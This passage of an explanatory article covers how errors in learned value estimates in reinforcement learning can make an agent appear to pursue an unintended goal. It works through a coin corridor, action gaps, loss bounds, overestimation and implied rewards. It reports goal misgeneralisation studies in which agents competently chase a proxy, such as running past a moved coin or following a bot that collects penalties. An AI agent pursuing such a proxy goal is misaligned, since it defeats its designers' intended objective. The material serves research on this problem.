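# How errors in learned value estimates can change an agent's apparent goal when its environment changes

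## What are reward, value and a learned value estimate?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical scores for the results. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, control robots and adjust language models. A decision often affects the score only much later, so many agents rely on a learned estimate of how much score a situation will eventually lead to. Some agents choose actions directly from this estimate, and others use it to learn how to act. The estimate is almost never exact. Its errors usually do little harm, but they sometimes change what the agent does. After the environment changes, they can change its actions so consistently that the agent appears to be pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

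### Reward, policy and discount

A state is a description of the agent's situation at one moment, such as the arrangement of pieces on a chessboard. In each state the agent takes an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a number for that step. In the standard mathematical setting, the Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives the action the agent takes in each state, or the probability that it takes each possible action.

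The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over the whole run, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, written $\gamma$ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If the rewards arrive in the order $r_0, r_1, r_2$ and so on, the quantity to maximise is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes on the next step, 9 if it comes one step later, and about 3.5 if it comes ten steps later.

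A corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right, illustrates all of these ideas. The agent can step left or right, but a step left from cell 0 hits a wall and leaves the agent where it was. A coin lies in cell 4. Entering that cell gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, which is one complete run of the task. Every other step gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

Reward and value are easy to confuse here. Value is how good a cell is to be in. Cell 2 has a higher value than cell 0 because it is closer to the coin, even though moving among cells 0, 1 and 2 yields no reward.

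### Optimal value and the Bellman equation

The optimal value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the largest expected discounted sum of future rewards obtainable from that state. The sum is averaged over possible outcomes because most environments involve chance. The optimal action value, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible. $V^*(s)$ is therefore the largest $Q^*(s,a)$ over the available actions.

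Both obey a condition that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \big[\, R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V^*(s') \,\big]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the state that comes next, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the states that might come next. In words, a state's optimal value equals the best available combination of reward now and discounted optimal value of what follows. The version for actions is

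$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

This gives values in terms of other values. To avoid circularity, dynamic programming starts from a state whose value is known and works backwards. In the corridor, the episode ends in cell 4 and no reward follows, so the value there is 0. A step right from cell 3 collects the coin, so cell 3 has a value of 10. Cell 2 is one step further away, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. In the same way, cell 1 has a value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and cell 0 has a value of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29.

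| Cell | $Q^*$ of stepping right | $Q^*$ of stepping left | $V^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.29 | 6.56 | 7.29 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 6.56 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.29 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.1 | 10 |

In the row for cell 2, going right is worth 9 and going left, away from the coin, is worth 7.29. Going left is still worth this much because $Q^*$ assumes that the agent acts optimally afterwards. An agent that steps left can turn round at once and reach the coin two steps later than if it had gone right.

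A computer doesn't need to know which cell to start from. In value iteration, the usual form of the method, the program fills the table with arbitrary numbers, then repeatedly replaces every entry with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. If the corridor starts at all zeros, the first sweep gets cell 3 right, the second gets cell 2 right, and by the fourth every entry is correct. The largest error in the table starts at 10 and falls to 9, 8.1, 7.29 and then 0. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives the general rule: each sweep reduces the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value.

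The essay *Coherence of Caches and Agents* suggests thinking of such a table as a cache, a store of answers that the program computes once so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Its first example is a stored list of Fibonacci numbers, where each entry should be the sum of the previous two. If 3, 5 and 11 appear in a row, there must be an error, and we can tell without looking at the rest of the list. The Bellman equation allows the same kind of spot check. Suppose cell 1 of the corridor holds 8.5. Its better neighbour holds 9, so the equation gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the entry is 0.4 too high. That difference, the stored estimate minus the value the Bellman equation gives from the estimates of the next states, is the Bellman residual. Cell 0 also fails the check, although its 7.29 is correct, because 0.9 × 8.5 is 7.65. So the check shows that neighbouring entries are inconsistent,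 but not which one is wrong. If every entry passes and the values at the end are right, the whole table is right. The essay also points out that an agent acting on a corrupted table falls short of its goal when its path reaches the corrupted part. Bad entries elsewhere can go unnoticed.

### Learning an estimate

An exact table is rarely possible for real problems, partly because they have too many states. If the corridor had thirty doors, each either open or shut, its five cells would become more than five billion states. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$. Murphy uses the standard name, the curse of dimensionality, for the way the number of states multiplies with every independent feature of the situation. Value iteration also requires knowing in advance what every action does and what reward it brings, and an agent in a new task knows neither.

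So the agent learns an approximation instead, $\hat V(s)$ or $\hat Q(s,a)$, usually using a neural network with far fewer adjustable weights than there are states. The network produces a number for any state, including states that never came up in training, based on their resemblance to states that did. Large problems would be intractable without this generalization. It also means that the agent has a value estimate, which may look very confident, for situations it knows nothing about.

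The most common way to train the estimate is temporal-difference learning. After each step the program compares its old estimate with a slightly better-informed one and moves part of the way towards it:

$$\hat V(s) \leftarrow \hat V(s) + \eta\,\big[\, r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s) \,\big]$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the estimate moves, and the quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error. Suppose that early in training the corridor agent has $\hat V = 6$ for cell 2 and $\hat V = 8$ for cell 3, and steps from cell 2 to cell 3 with reward 0. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the error is 1.2. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for cell 2 rises from 6 to 6.6.

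The update's target was 7.2 rather than the correct value of 9 because it relied on the estimate of 8 for cell 3, which was itself too low. Researchers call this use of one estimate to correct another bootstrapping. Only the rewards provide information that isn't itself an estimate. When the agent steps from cell 3 onto the coin, the target is exactly 10, and over repeated runs this corrects the estimate for cell 3 and, through it, the estimates for earlier cells in the corridor.

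Monte Carlo estimation waits until the end of the episode and uses the true total reward. This avoids relying on other estimates, but the agent learns nothing until the episode ends. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* compares this method with temporal-difference learning, using a commuter's forecasts of the drive home as an example. On leaving the highway, the driver expects the rest of the trip to take 15 minutes, but a slow truck makes it take 23. A Monte Carlo learner discovers the 8-minute error only on arriving home. A temporal-difference learner starts correcting the forecast 10 minutes after the exit, when the driver is stuck behind the truck and expects another 10 minutes. The time since the exit and the time still expected add up to 20 minutes, so the forecast of 15 was at least 5 minutes too low.

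There is a wrinkle in what exactly the update learns. In the form above, it estimates the value of whatever policy the agent is currently following, which equals $V^*$ only if that policy is optimal. A close relative, Q-learning, aims at $Q^*$ even while the agent experiments with bad moves, because its target assumes the best next action and ignores the one the agent actually takes:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a') - \hat Q(s,a) \,\big]$$

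Murphy explains that Q-learning with a table provably converges to $Q^*$ if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. No trained network meets the first condition. Murphy also notes that temporal-difference learning with neural networks can diverge, so that the estimates never settle. Engineers have techniques that usually keep training stable, and the resulting estimate is typically good in states the agent has visited often and of unknown accuracy elsewhere.

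### Acting on an estimate

How much damage a bad estimate can do depends on how it connects to behaviour, and there are three common arrangements.

In the simplest case, the agent is greedy, which means it computes $\hat Q(s,a)$ for each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. During training it usually also takes occasional random actions, to learn about ones it would otherwise never try. A greedy agent in cell 2 with exact estimates compares 9 with 7.29 and goes right. It doesn't need to know where its actions lead, because $\hat Q$ already accounts for that. Since the agent chooses using only $\hat Q$, an error in $\hat Q$ can directly change which action it takes.

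An agent with a model of its environment can use lookahead instead. It simulates some steps ahead, adds up the discounted rewards along the way, and applies $\hat V$ only to the state where the simulation stops. For a simulation of $n$ steps the score of a line of play is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{n-1} + \gamma^n \hat V(s_n).$$

From cell 1, two simulated steps to the right end in cell 3 and score 0 + 0 + 0.81 × $\hat V(3)$. If $\hat V(3)$ is still 8, the score is 6.48, which is 1.62 too low. Three simulated steps reach the coin and give the correct score of 8.1 without using the estimate. Game-playing programs often simulate steps ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which runs most of its simulations on the promising branches. The review *Beyond Games* (2023) classes it as planning at decision time.

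The remaining arrangement splits the job between two networks (or two parts of one). *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes an actor that selects actions and a critic that estimates value and passes the temporal-difference error back to the actor as feedback. In the earlier example, stepping right from cell 2 gives an error of +1.2. The step turns out better than the critic estimated, so training makes "right" in cell 2 somewhat more likely. Stepping left, into a cell with an estimate of 5, would give an error of 0.9 × 5 − 6 = −1.5, and training would make "left" less likely.

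After training, the actor chooses actions without the critic, so engineers can delete the critic without changing the agent's behaviour. The critic's errors therefore affect behaviour only through what the actor learned from them during training. Any errors the critic would make in a new environment have no effect by themselves. In an agent that chooses the action with the highest estimated value, or uses value estimates to look ahead, the same errors would directly affect the next action.

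### Failing in a new environment

After training, agents usually meet situations that differ from those they were trained in, which is called distribution shift. Agents go wrong under distribution shift in two different ways. In a capability failure, the agent becomes incompetent, getting stuck or flailing about with no recognisable goal. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent still acts competently but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case, in which an agent had learned to fetch a coin at the far end of a video-game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

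*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a single agent that failed in both ways. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot around an obstacle course. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they kept its view normal but replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that bot past every obstacle and kept collecting penalties, which it could observe. Doing nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1, so here the agent's competence made the result worse.

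The two failures also need different fixes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. Improving the model should make the agent more competent, but if it plans towards the wrong goal, it may just get better at reaching that goal.

Goal misgeneralisation doesn't require a mistake in the reward. The reward for the spheres was correct throughout, and the agent scored badly by it. An agent with a badly written reward, by contrast, can score very well while doing something nobody wanted. Goal misgeneralisation needs only a proxy goal, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes as a reward function that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the true one in most training situations and for radically different behaviour in some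 new ones. In the corridor, reaching the right-hand end is a proxy for reaching the coin. As long as the coin lies in cell 4, a reward of 10 for reaching either one gives the agent the same reward on every step and produces the same table of 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10.

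## When does an error in the value estimate change the next action?

A learned table for the corridor will rarely hold exactly 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10, but many errors don't change what the agent does. An error changes a greedy agent's next action only if it changes which estimate is largest.

### The action gap

If we add 100 to both action values in cell 2, the agent compares 109 with 107.29 and still goes right. The constant can differ between cells, as long as every action within a cell gets the same one. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that overestimating all values by the same amount would not change the agent's preferences. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) uses the general version in a proof about reward learning, where any transformation that preserves the differences between actions also preserves the greedy policy.

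An agent that stores only state values and scores each action by looking one step ahead is an exception, because the value at the end of an episode stays at zero while the other values rise. Suppose $\hat V$ is 3 too high in each of cells 0 to 3. In cell 3, a step right still scores 10, but a step left scores 0.9 × (9 + 3) = 10.8, so the agent steps back to cell 2. There, a step right scores 11.7 and a step left scores 9.99, so it returns to cell 3. The agent keeps moving back and forth between the two cells and never picks up the coin. Any uniform excess above about 2.11 has this effect.

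The action gap is the difference in optimal action value between the best and second-best actions in a state. In cell 2 it is 9 − 7.29 = 1.71. If every estimate is within $e$ of the true value, the best action can be underestimated by at most $e$ and the second-best overestimated by at most $e$, so errors can shrink the gap by at most $2e$. Errors smaller than half the gap can't change the choice, though at exactly half the two estimates could tie. In cell 2, half the gap is 0.855. If the agent underestimates right and overestimates left by 0.8 each, the estimates are 8.2 and 8.09, and it still goes right. If the errors are 0.9, the estimates are 8.1 and 8.19, and it goes left. Larger errors don't always change the choice, because an error of +5 in both estimates leaves the difference between them unchanged.

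The gaps in cells 0 to 3 are 0.73, 1.54, 1.71 and 1.9. Away from the wall, a wrong turn delays the coin by two steps, which reduces the return by 19% of the cell's value, so the gap shrinks as the coin gets further away. In a longer corridor, fifty steps from the coin, the value would be about 0.057 and the gap about 0.011, so errors of 0.006 could make the agent turn round.

### How much reward the agent can lose

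One wrong step often loses little reward, but an agent with a bad value estimate may repeat the mistake many times. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, bounded the total loss, slightly tightening an earlier result by Dimitri Bertsekas. They assume the agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities, looks one step ahead, and has a $\hat V$ within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*$ at every state.

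Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected discounted reward that the agent's greedy policy $\pi$ actually collects from state $s$, and let $L(s) = V^*(s) - V^\pi(s)$ be the loss. Take the state $z$ where the loss is largest. Call the optimal action there $a$ and the agent's choice $b$. The agent chose $b$, so $b$ must have looked at least as good:

$$R(z,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,\hat V(s'_a) \;\le\; R(z,b) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,\hat V(s'_b),$$

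where $s'_a$ and $s'_b$ are the states that follow. Replacing $\hat V$ with $V^*$ changes each side by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, which gives

$$Q^*(z,a) - Q^*(z,b) \le 2\gamma\varepsilon.$$

This would be the whole cost if the agent acted optimally from then on. It keeps following $\pi$ instead, and from the next state it can lose at most $L(z)$ again, discounted by one step. So $L(z) \le 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma L(z)$, and therefore

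$$L(z) \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The bound has a factor of 2 because one estimate can be too low while the other is too high. It has $\gamma$ in the numerator because the agent uses $\hat V$ one step into the future, and simulating further ahead discounts the error more. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ accounts for repeated errors, since $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ equals 10 at a discount of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. For $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound is 18 at a discount of 0.9 and 198 at 0.99. If the agent is greedy on $\hat Q$, the error is in the action value itself, so the $\gamma$ in the numerator disappears and the bounds become 20 and 200. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves that the bound for $\hat V$ holds with the same constant for agents that account for the riskiness of outcomes.

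An agent can lose as much as this bound allows. Suppose each step spent in a room gives a reward of −1.8, while leaving gives 0 and leads to a state where all later rewards are 0. The optimal value is then 0 both inside and outside the room. Let $\hat V$ be +1 for the room and −1 for outside, so each estimate is off by 1. At a discount of 0.9, leaving scores 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 and staying scores −1.8 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.9. An agent that breaks the tie in favour of staying will stay forever, for a total discounted loss of 1.8 × 10 = 18. The bound is tight in cases like this one, where the errors favour the worse action as much as possible and the agent repeats the same mistake at every step.

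In the corridor, the figure of 18 is useless because no cell is worth more than 10 and no policy scores below 0, so the agent can't lose more than 10 anyway. The bound excludes possible losses only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.56, and even then it can be far above the true loss. For $\varepsilon = 0.4$ it allows a loss of 7.2, but the true loss is zero, because the errors can narrow any gap by at most 2 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.72 and the smallest gap in the corridor is 0.729.

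In practice, nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ without also knowing $V^*$. Singh and Yee note that $\varepsilon$ is at most the largest Bellman residual divided by $1-\gamma$. The corrupted corridor table with 8.5 in cell 1 has a largest residual of 0.4, which guarantees only that $\varepsilon$ is at most 4, and hence that the loss is at most 72, although the real error was 0.4.

Their last caveat, that a small loss need not mean near success, matters most for an agent's apparent goal. An agent that starts fifty steps from the coin and never reaches it loses only 0.057 in discounted reward, so it is almost optimal by that measure even though it fails the task completely. The bound limits how much reward an agent loses, but not how different its behaviour looks.

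### Why agents often do better than the bound

Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to explain why agents often perform almost optimally while their value estimates are still far off. His example is a chain of 500 states with some randomness in the moves and a discount factor of 0.95. By the time value iteration had reduced the largest error tenfold, it had reduced the performance loss about seventyfold.

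His explanation is that a wrong choice requires a small gap, and a small gap makes the wrong choice cheap. If the action values are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the agent can only go wrong in states with a gap of at most $2\varepsilon$, and each mistake then costs at most $2\varepsilon$ before its repetitions are counted. What remains is how common such states are. Farahmand assumes that the probability of meeting a gap between 0 and $t$ is at most $c\,t^{\zeta}$, for some constants $c$ and $\zeta$. The loss is then at most a constant times

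$$\varepsilon^{1+\zeta}.$$

With $\zeta = 0$, the assumption adds nothing, and the loss scales with the error as in the classical bound. With $\zeta = 1$, halving the error halves both the loss from a mistake and the share of states where one is possible, so the bound on the overall loss falls to a quarter. Exact ties don't count because both actions are equally good. The proof covers problems with two actions.

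Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, found the same pattern for agents that combine a learned $\hat V$ with a predictive model, and proved that the exponent can't be improved for a single step. He also constructed a three-step task in which the agent's model gets two rewards slightly wrong. The resulting error $\eta$ in the action scores is just large enough to reverse a choice, and it leaves a permanent loss of nearly $2\gamma\eta$ even when the rest of the learning process is perfect. The gaps are a property of the task, and in some tasks they aren't favourable.

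Tasks with continuous actions, such as setting a price or an order quantity, almost never have an action gap. If the best price is 10.00, then 10.01 is nearly as good. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2026) instead uses how steeply the value falls away from the best action and how smoothly the estimation error varies between neighbouring actions. An error that raises the estimated value of all nearby prices by about the same amount hardly changes which price looks best. In favourable cases, a hundred times more data makes the estimate ten times more accurate, but the loss from acting on it falls by a factor of about a hundred. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn prove matching upper and lower bounds on these rates and verify the smoothness condition in examples from inventory control and service allocation.

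The choice of action can still be unstable. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning* that exact and near ties between action values can make the optimal decision rule sensitive to tiny perturbations. Two training runs could then produce agents that score almost the same but act differently.

### Why choosing the maximum favours overestimates

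An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the agent picks the largest, whose error averages about 1.54. That average would be about 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, relates this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to have overestimated the object's value.

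Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver proved that if $m$ actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero with a mean square of $C$, then the largest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For ten actions and $C = 1$, this lower bound is $1/3$. The errors don't need to be independent or normally distributed for this to hold.

When several actions are equally good, the agent loses no reward if errors change which one it picks. But through bootstrapping, the errors can affect earlier choices that do matter. The Q-learning target includes the maximum of the next state's estimates, and any excess in that maximum passes back to earlier states. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to a room with ten actions, each worth 9, and the right door leads to a room with one action, worth 10. If the errors are standard normal, the highest estimate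 in the left room averages 10.54. With a discount factor of 0.9, the estimated value averages 9.49 for the left door and 9 for the right, while their true values are 8.1 and 9. On average, training favours the worse door because there are more estimates behind it that could be too high.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this effect. They showed that when errors are spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the maximum over $n$ equally good actions is too high by $\varepsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$ on average, or 0.82$\varepsilon$ for ten actions. The excess disappears when the best action is so much better than the second-best that their error ranges don't overlap. For a 60-step path with five actions at each step and a single reward of 1 at the goal, they expect Q-learning to fail once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.00943.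 This prediction assumes unfavourable conditions along the path, but their experiments were consistent with it. A simulated robot that had to steer round an obstacle failed to learn at all with a discount factor of 0.98. With one kind of network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no state could be worth more than 1.

In van Hasselt's roulette experiment, an agent can walk away or make any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average. The optimal action is to walk away, which neither wins nor loses money. But after 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning with a standard learning rate valued each bet at between \$22.63 and \$22.67. A greedy agent with those values would keep gambling, and an observer might well conclude that gambling was its goal.

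Double Q-learning, the remedy he proposed, keeps two estimates learned from separate experience. One selects the best next action and the other supplies its value, so a chance overestimate in the first doesn't carry over into the second. The method can underestimate values instead. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver later adapted it to DQN, a deep-network version of Q-learning that played Atari games. DQN's estimates had consistently ended up higher than the rewards it obtained, and in two games with extreme overestimation its scores fell when the overestimation began. The adapted version estimated values more accurately and scored much higher on several games. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement learning and notes that bootstrapping can make it persist throughout training.

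### Low average error and individual choices

Singh and Yee's bound applies only if the error is at most $\varepsilon$ at every state. Training usually reduces an average, typically the squared error over the states in the data, and this average can be low even when the estimate at some state is very wrong.

Suppose the corridor agent spent only 50 of its 10,000 training steps in cell 0. Its $\hat V$ is 5 too high in that cell, at 12.29, and exact everywhere else, so the average absolute error over the training steps is only 0.025. If the agent starts in cell 1 and looks one step ahead, a step left scores 0.9 × 12.29 = 11.06 and a step right scores 8.1, so it goes left. In cell 0, walking into the wall also scores 11.06, against 7.29 for going right, so the agent stays there forever. An agent that starts in cell 2 still goes straight to the coin.

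A value estimate can match its data exactly and still mislead a greedy agent. In one demonstration, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver gave ten actions identical true values and fitted a separate polynomial to noise-free samples of each. The more flexible polynomials matched the samples but had larger errors between them. Each action was missing different samples, so at most points at least one of the ten curves was too high. Averaging the ten estimates would dilute such an error, but a greedy agent chooses the action with the highest estimate, which at those points is an overestimate.

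Average error can still support a guarantee if the average gives enough weight to the right states. Van Roy (2005), in *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, found that bounds on the loss improve when the fit weights states by how often the resulting policy visits them. Farahmand's theorem also has a version for average error, but it benefits less from large gaps. With $\zeta = 1$, the loss scales with the square of the worst-case error, but only with the 4/3 power of the root-mean-square error. For the mean absolute error, the exponent is 1 whatever the gaps. Both average-error bounds also multiply the error by a coefficient that measures how far a policy's frequency of visiting a state could exceed that state's weight in the average. If a policy can reach states that have no weight, the coefficient is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, so a change in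 the mix of states can remove the guarantee.

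## Can a wrong value estimate be read as a different goal?

An agent that acts on a wrong value estimate can lose much of the reward its designers meant it to collect. But for any bounded value estimate, a short calculation gives a reward function that makes the estimate exactly right. An agent that acts on the estimate is optimal for this function, called the implied reward. Even a table of random numbers has an implied reward, so the calculation can't by itself show that the agent has a goal.

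### The reward implied by an action-value estimate

Value iteration starts from the rewards and solves the Bellman equation for the values. To find the implied reward, we start from the values and solve for the rewards. Given any estimate $\hat Q$, define

$$\hat R(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,\max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a').$$

Moving the last term to the other side gives the Bellman equation for $\hat Q$, with $\hat R$ as the reward. A sweep of value iteration with this reward therefore leaves $\hat Q$ unchanged. Each sweep also reduces the largest difference between $\hat Q$ and the optimal action values for $\hat R$ to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value, so that difference must already be 0. So $\hat Q$ is the optimal action value for $\hat R$, and an agent that is greedy in $\hat Q$ is optimal for $\hat R$.

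If the estimate is exact, the formula gives the true reward. In the corridor with the coin in cell 4, stepping right from cell 2 has an implied reward of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and stepping left from cell 2 has an implied reward of 7.29 − 0.9 × 8.1 = 0. Stepping right from cell 3 has an implied reward of 10 − 0 = 10, which is the reward for reaching the coin. If the estimate is wrong, the implied reward equals the true reward plus the Bellman residual for that state and action.

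Small errors imply a small change in the reward. If $\hat Q$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^*$ everywhere, the first term of the formula is off by at most $\varepsilon$ and the second by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, so the implied reward is within $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$ of the true one. But a small change in the reward can still change behaviour completely. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves this for states where two actions tie, using the same inversion. The proof raises the value of one tied action slightly and solves for the reward that would justify the new values. That reward is almost identical to the original, but it makes only that action optimal. The numerical distance between two rewards is therefore a poor guide to how differently agents pursuing them would act.

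### The corridor with the coin moved

Now suppose someone moves the coin to cell 0 after training. Taking the coin gives a reward of 10 and removes it, but does not end the episode. Entering cell 4 still ends the episode but no longer gives any reward. The agent acts greedily with respect to $\hat Q$, which was exact in training and takes only the agent's position as input.

The input doesn't include the coin, so the table is the same as before. In cell 2 the agent still compares 9 for right with 7.29 for left. It goes right, enters cell 4 and finishes with no reward. The true values are now reversed, because going left reaches the coin in two steps and is worth 9, while stepping right and then walking back is worth 7.29.

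The implied reward in the new corridor is as follows.

| Step | True reward | Implied reward | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 3, into cell 4 | 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | +10 |
| Left from cell 1, onto the coin | 10 | 6.56 − 0.9 × 7.29 = 0 | −10 |
| Any other step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is badly wrong in two places under the designers' reward, but it has no errors under the reward "10 for entering cell 4", and the agent takes the shortest path to that reward. An observer who watched the agent walk away from the coin to the far end would probably guess the same goal, so the implied reward and the apparent goal are the same here.

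Moving the coin did not change the network's weights. Before the move, the value estimate fit the intended reward and the proxy equally well. Afterward, it was wrong for the intended reward but still exact for the proxy.

### State values with one step of lookahead

An agent that stores only $\hat V$ and looks one step ahead takes the action with the highest $R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,\hat V(s')$. Its implied reward is a little different, because the true reward already plays a part in each choice. Write the Bellman residual at state $s$ as

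$$\delta(s) = \hat V(s) - \max_a \big[\, R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,\hat V(s') \,\big].$$

Suppose the environment paid an extra $\delta(s)$ for each step that begins in $s$, whichever action the agent takes. The reward would then be $R(s,a) + \delta(s)$, and the right-hand side of the Bellman equation would become

$$\max_a \big[\, R(s,a) + \delta(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,\hat V(s') \,\big] = \delta(s) + \big(\hat V(s) - \delta(s)\big) = \hat V(s).$$

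So $\hat V$ is the optimal value function for the new reward, $R + \delta$. Because $\delta$ is the same for every action in a state, it doesn't affect which action scores highest, and the agent chooses exactly the actions that are optimal for $R + \delta$.

For example, the agent that shuttled between cells 2 and 3, with the coin in cell 4, had estimates of 10.29, 11.1, 12 and 13 for cells 0 to 3. The residuals are 0.3 in cells 0, 1 and 2, and 13 − 10.8 = 2.2 in cell 3. Under the implied reward, each step earns the residual of the cell where it begins, and the coin earns another 10. Taking the coin from cell 3 earns 2.2 + 10 = 12.2 and ends the episode. Shuttling from cell 3 earns 2.2 and 0.3 alternately, for a discounted total of (2.2 + 0.9 × 0.3)/(1 − 0.81) = 13. Shuttling is therefore the optimal policy under this reward, by a margin of 0.8.

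When an agent acts on $\hat Q$, each action has its own residual, which can cancel a true reward entirely, as the −10 cancelled the coin. When an agent uses $\hat V$ with one step of lookahead, the residual is the same for every action in a state, so the coin still counts for its full 10. The agent passes it up only if the estimates make something else worth more, and it may therefore act differently from the $\hat Q$ agent in the corridor with the moved coin.

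Neither result covers an actor that a critic trained, because the actor doesn't choose by maximising the critic's estimate.

Another way to interpret a wrong value estimate is to keep the true reward and look for a policy that the estimate describes correctly. *Inverse Policy Evaluation for Value-based Sequential Decision-making* (Chan, De Asis and Sutton, 2020) takes this approach and chooses the policy that fits the estimate best, though an exact fit may not exist. In the paper's 500-step runs on a two-state task, Q-learning's estimates sometimes left the range of values that any policy could achieve. The corridor table with 12.29 in cell 0 has the same problem, since no policy can collect more than 10. Such a table is a correct forecast only if we change the reward, here by adding about 1.23 for each step the agent spends in cell 0 and subtracting about 2.96 for each step that begins in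 cell 1.

### Final outcomes and short-term rewards

An agent that moves up and down a corridor forever doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal, even though its behaviour implies a reward, as any agent's does. John Wentworth's essay *Coherence of Caches and Agents* suggests distinguishing such agents from those that do seem to pursue a goal by asking what kind of reward each could be maximising.

His example is a game in which a player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn, the player can double the number if it is divisible by 5, add 2, subtract 1, or apply a rule that halves even numbers and replaces an odd number $n$ with $3n + 1$. A choice that doesn't apply, or that would take the number out of range, leaves the number unchanged. Only the final number earns points. From 23, the player can stay at 23 or move to 22, 25 or 70, so the stored value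 of 23 on one turn must equal the largest of the stored values of those four numbers on the next turn.

That condition holds however many points each final number is worth, because the points enter the calculation only on the last turn and the links between earlier turns depend only on the rules of the game. A table that breaks one of these links can't be the correct value table for any way of scoring the final number. Wentworth concludes that a system acting on such a table doesn't maximise any utility (the quantity an agent is trying to maximise) over final outcomes.

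A broken link between turns means that the stored numbers cannot be correct values for any final goal, but the player's choices may still be right. If someone adds 100 to every entry for turn 5, the links to turns 4 and 6 break, but every comparison between options on the same turn stays the same, so the player still reaches the best final number.

Wentworth's other argument avoids this difficulty because it concerns choices directly. A system might trade a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie, when it could have kept what it had each time. If it always picks the option with the higher final value, and picks at random between equals, then the carrot must be worth more than the cookie, the pizza more than the carrot and the cookie more than the pizza. No set of final values satisfies all three conditions. If the system can break ties in any way, the three items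 must all be worth the same, so their values don't explain its choices among them. A reward of 1 for each swap would explain those choices, but it rewards swapping rather than what the system ends up with.

The swap reward is one case of a general result. If short-term utility is allowed, every value table is correct for some utility. A formula in the comments under the essay is meant to show this, but its sign appears to be reversed, so it is worth deriving again. Let $u_L$ be the utility of the final state, let $u_S$ be a utility earned on each turn, and suppose the system maximises the final utility plus the sum of the short-term ones. Take any table $V(x,t)$ that agrees with $u_L$ on the last turn. For the table to be correct, it must satisfy

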